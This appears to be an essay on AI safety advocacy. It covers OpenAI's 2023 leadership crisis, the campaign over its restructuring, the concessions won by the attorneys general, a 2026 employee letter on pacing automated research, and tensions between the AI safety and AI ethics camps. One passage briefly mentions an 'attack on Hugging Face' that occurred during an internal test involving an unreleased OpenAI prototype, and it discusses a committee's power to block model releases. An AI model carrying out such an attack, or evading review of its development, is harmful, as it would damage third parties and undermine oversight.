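The directors' silence let other people explain the dismissal. But the directors were protecting Murati, and a board that publicly calls its chief executive a liar can expect a lawsuit. Altman might also have used any advance warning to organise his supporters.

These are good reasons for withholding the screenshots, but they don't justify saying almost nothing. On the Monday, Shear said that the board had not acted over a specific disagreement about safety. The directors could have said this on the Friday without exposing anyone. They could also have mentioned Altman's undisclosed ownership of the startup fund, which didn't depend on Murati's word. Saying these things might not have saved them, but it would have made them harder to portray as zealots.

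### Separating misconduct from danger

Whether Altman misled his directors is a separate question from whether AI is dangerous. When an advocate presents the two claims as one, a listener who doubts either can easily reject both. Warren and Trahan weakened their 2024 letter to OpenAI this way by adding a doubtful story about Altman's removal to well-supported complaints about safety staff.

Dario Amodei would object that the claims can't be separated, because a dishonest leader of an AI company is himself a danger. He has a point, but an advocate who makes that argument can still give separate evidence for each part, first showing that a review did not happen and then explaining why it mattered. Kokotajlo's complaint about Microsoft's early release of GPT-4 was of this kind. It turned out to be correct, and people could check it without believing that AI might cause human extinction. Such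 complaints seldom make headlines, however.

### Working with companies or against them

After Altman's return, some forum users concluded that the movement had been too friendly to AI companies. They said it had spent tens of millions of dollars and nearly a decade ingratiating itself with OpenAI in the belief that board seats would bring influence. They wanted to try public pressure, as other campaigners do. Others replied that the dispute might not have been about safety. Later evidence supports that reply, but the first group was still right to doubt the value of board seats, which gave the directors too little power even to remove a chief executive they didn't trust.

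In a survey of prominent AI safety experts, METR researcher Daniel Filan expressed worry about the field's closeness to AI companies. If people who feared climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, he said, "you might think that something was going wrong" (Transformer, *The AI safety movement needs normies*).

But without allies inside the companies, the AI safety field would know very little about what happens there. Most of what the public has learned about OpenAI's safety practices came from people who worked there, including Murati, Leike and Sutskever. Courts and inspectors can force companies to hand over evidence, but they need to know what to ask for.

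Advocates who openly confront a company may also lose access to it, though Encode didn't. Less than a year after OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, which had backed Musk's case, the group helped to organise an open letter that OpenAI endorsed. But Encode works on policy and doesn't need to see unreleased models, so it has much less to lose than an evaluator such as METR, which does.

### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

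The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring is the best example of an alliance whose members did not have to agree about AI. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation would "run and control" its business, while the nonprofit would support projects in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had no more say over the technology than any other minority shareholder.

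In April 2025 a coalition of more than 50 California nonprofits and community groups petitioned the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. The same month a separate group, Not For Private Gain, wrote to Bonta and to Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated. *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the group's more than 30 signatories included Nobel laureates, law professors and nine former OpenAI employees.

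Their argument came from charity law. A charity has to use its assets for its stated purpose, and the attorney general can act for the people it is meant to benefit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that in OpenAI's case those people are "all of humanity". In its open letter, Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI's purpose is to make sure artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, not to build it, so OpenAI couldn't justify the plan just by showing that it would raise more money to build with. Nor could OpenAI simply pay the nonprofit for giving up control, because the nonprofit needed that control to carry out its purpose. "No sale price can compensate for loss of control," the group wrote, as NBC DFW reported.

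One signatory, former employee Nisan Stiennon, said that OpenAI might build something "that could get us all killed". But the legal argument would be the same for a charity that made cancer drugs. A union leader worried about jobs could support that argument, and so could a foundation that thought the public was being underpaid.

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Ten days later its lawyers answered the California coalition in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). Obsolete reported that they named Musk nearly twenty times and suggested that the arguments against the restructuring echoed those of competitors. Meanwhile OpenAI was emailing coalition members to offer a partnership built on "trust, transparency, and shared goals". Not For Private Gain replied that none of its signatories worked for a competitor and that it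 had taken no money from one.

In a second letter to the attorneys general, Not For Private Gain said that the announcement of 5 May "might be a step in the right direction" but lacked detail. The new company's directors would still only have to balance the mission against profit, and legal scholars could not find a case of a Delaware court holding a public benefit corporation liable for neglecting its mission. The group suggested writing the mission's priority into the new company's founding documents.

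### What the attorneys general obtained

In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring, in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the old structure and the original plan:

| Question | Before the restructuring | Plan of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only in decisions about safety and security |
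| What does the nonprofit control? | The whole business | Almost nothing | The choice of directors, and approval of safety and security decisions |
| Who would govern artificial general intelligence? | The nonprofit | The company | The company, subject to those two powers |
| What is the nonprofit's financial share? | About 2 percent, plus all profits above a cap | Roughly 9 to 19 percent | 26 percent, plus a right to more shares if the company grows tenfold |

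The most important concession is that the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests.

The agreement signed by the California Attorney General (2025) also lets the state check on OpenAI. Senior managers must be available for quarterly meetings. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before it weakens the nonprofit's rights, and the state can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to examine the change. A San Francisco court would settle any dispute.

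### What the campaign did not get

The nonprofit lost its claim on profits above the cap and its right to govern artificial general intelligence. Not For Private Gain couldn't tell whether the larger shareholding made up for the lost profits, because OpenAI had not disclosed details of the caps or of the right to more shares. The group also worried that a reward for tenfold growth would tempt the nonprofit to favour speed.

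The nonprofit's control is also weaker than the table suggests. All but one of its directors also sat on the company's board, so they would mostly be supervising themselves. California required only one more of them to leave the company's board within a year. Other shareholders can remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the directors in any twelve months. OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to building artificial general intelligence, and to help it instead. Not For Private Gain welcomed the charter's survival, but noted that the promise was not in the company's founding documents and so did not legally bind the company.

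Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the OpenAI nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The nonprofit's directors did try to assert their authority in November 2023, but they lost within five days, so that example hardly helps OpenAI.

The attack on Hugging Face showed another limit of the committee's power to block releases. The attack happened during an internal test, and one of the two models involved was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so blocking releases could not have prevented it. The relevant power in this case was the committee's review of how OpenAI develops its models.

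It is hard to say how much the campaign affected the result. Jennings opened her review in October 2024, six months before the letters, and her office credited OpenAI's change of plan to pressure from her and Bonta. But OpenAI's founding documents now give the mission priority on safety and security issues, a narrower version of what Not For Private Gain proposed in May. The attorneys general may have reached the same idea on their own, but the campaign at least gave them a detailed legal argument and public support.

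### The July 2026 employee letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing that progress, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

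More than 1,100 people signed the open letter on the first day, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Zvi) reproduces a rough count in which about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind. About a quarter of the first signatories withheld their names, according to the copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026).

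The signatories agreed on little beyond the text. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to a panicked response in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who left in 2024, wanted the companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in.

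Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, thought the signatories were "softpedaling". He complained that they wrote only that a good future was "not guaranteed", when experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is nearer 2 percent or 90 percent. He said engineers with such doubts about a bridge would close it. Zvi agreed that the danger was greater than the text suggested but defended the vagueness, arguing that a blunter statement would have drawn fewer and less senior signatories.

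Both this letter and the restructuring campaign brought together people with different beliefs about AI. But the campaigners wrote to two officials who could block the transaction, and OpenAI had to make concessions to get their consent. The employees asked for tools that nobody had designed, and the government they asked had no duty to answer. Their request didn't require the companies to give anything up, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

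The employees could still make the worry credible in a way the campaigners couldn't. It is hard to dismiss as an obsession of effective altruists when the chief scientists of competing companies say they may need to slow down. Even Tyler Johnston, whose Midas Project had received one of OpenAI's subpoenas, told Nolan (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026) that such agreement among bitter rivals was "striking".

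Politicians soon took up the idea. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to pace development together.

### How the word "safety" divides possible allies

Many people who study the harms of AI don't consider themselves part of AI safety. Researchers in AI ethics usually work on existing problems, such as discrimination, surveillance and badly paid data work. When safety advocates called for a pause in March 2023, four researchers who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models objected. They wrote that AI's harms "are real and present" and come from the people and companies that use it, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. They wanted rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative work.

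Some of these critics saw the fight over Altman's removal as a distraction, whoever won. In an article republished by the University of Edinburgh (2023), one scholar argued that OpenAI, Microsoft and similar companies wanted to keep the public focused on hypothetical dangers or future benefits instead of present harm.

OpenAI's choice of words gives this complaint some support. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examined 424 articles published on OpenAI's website from December 2015 to July 2025. Only 16, or 3.8 percent, used "ethics" or a related word. In 2024 the company used "safe" and its variants 687 times, "risk" 386 times and "ethics" 7 times. "Ethics" was more common in OpenAI's research publications, 17 percent of which used some form of the word. Two of the three papers that used it most had outside co-authors.

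Wilfley and colleagues argue that talk of safety favours technical staff and compliance experts, while talk of alignment alienates affected communities, civil society and social scientists. That is plausible, but they counted words and did not ask any of those groups. Word counts can also mislead. An article about protecting children from chatbots may deal with an ethical problem but call it safety, and "policy" was very common on the site in 2017, but mostly as a technical term in machine learning. The study is therefore much better evidence of which vocabulary OpenAI prefers than of which problems the company neglects.

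The vocabulary can still have legal consequences. Under the 2025 agreements, the company's directors must put the mission first only on "safety and security issues". The full scope of the committee's powers is in a document OpenAI has not published. Not For Private Gain called it regrettable that the directors' duty did not clearly cover other areas where profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying. A group worried about jobs or discrimination can't be sure that the duty covers its concerns either.

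### Sharing control of the message

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, argued in spring 2026 that the movement needed "normies", meaning ordinary people with no connection to it. It described a March protest outside Anthropic's office that drew a few dozen to a couple of hundred people, mostly white men. Some of their demands were hedged, such as asking chief executives to commit to a pause if everyone else did. Many more people were angry about jobs, children's safety and data centres. Transformer concluded that advocates would have to give up some control of their message to work with those people.

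Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress would regulate AI anyway and that whichever groups had organised would shape the law. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction, called the other issues "side roads" to the same destination.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a popular movement would drop the risk of catastrophe in favour of causes that draw crowds, such as bans on data centres. He thinks the field's main strengths are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy campaign could damage both. Sherman's career shows why Leicht worries. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to lead its public engagement but parted with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he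 regretted the language. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and the man police arrested had written about the existential risks of AI.

Transformer replied that decades of climate activism had led to few attacks on oil executives, and that organised politics gives angry people a better option than violence. It added that extinction already ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in one poll, so a narrow movement might not get extinction risk addressed in law either.

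The restructuring campaign offers some evidence on dilution. The first promise in California's agreement is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state, and another is a vague commitment to reduce risks to teenagers. Bloomberg Government's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported that Bonta had been discussing chatbots and children with Altman a month earlier. These local and immediate concerns did not displace the committee's power to stop a dangerous model. But the campaigners had asked for control of OpenAI, which was useful to all of them. Allies who want different laws from a busy legislature may have to choose which to pursue.

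An alliance can also be broad and still be open about the fear of catastrophe. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from left and right, according to the Center for AI Safety. But signing takes much less effort than campaigning, and few signatories had to give up another cause to do it.
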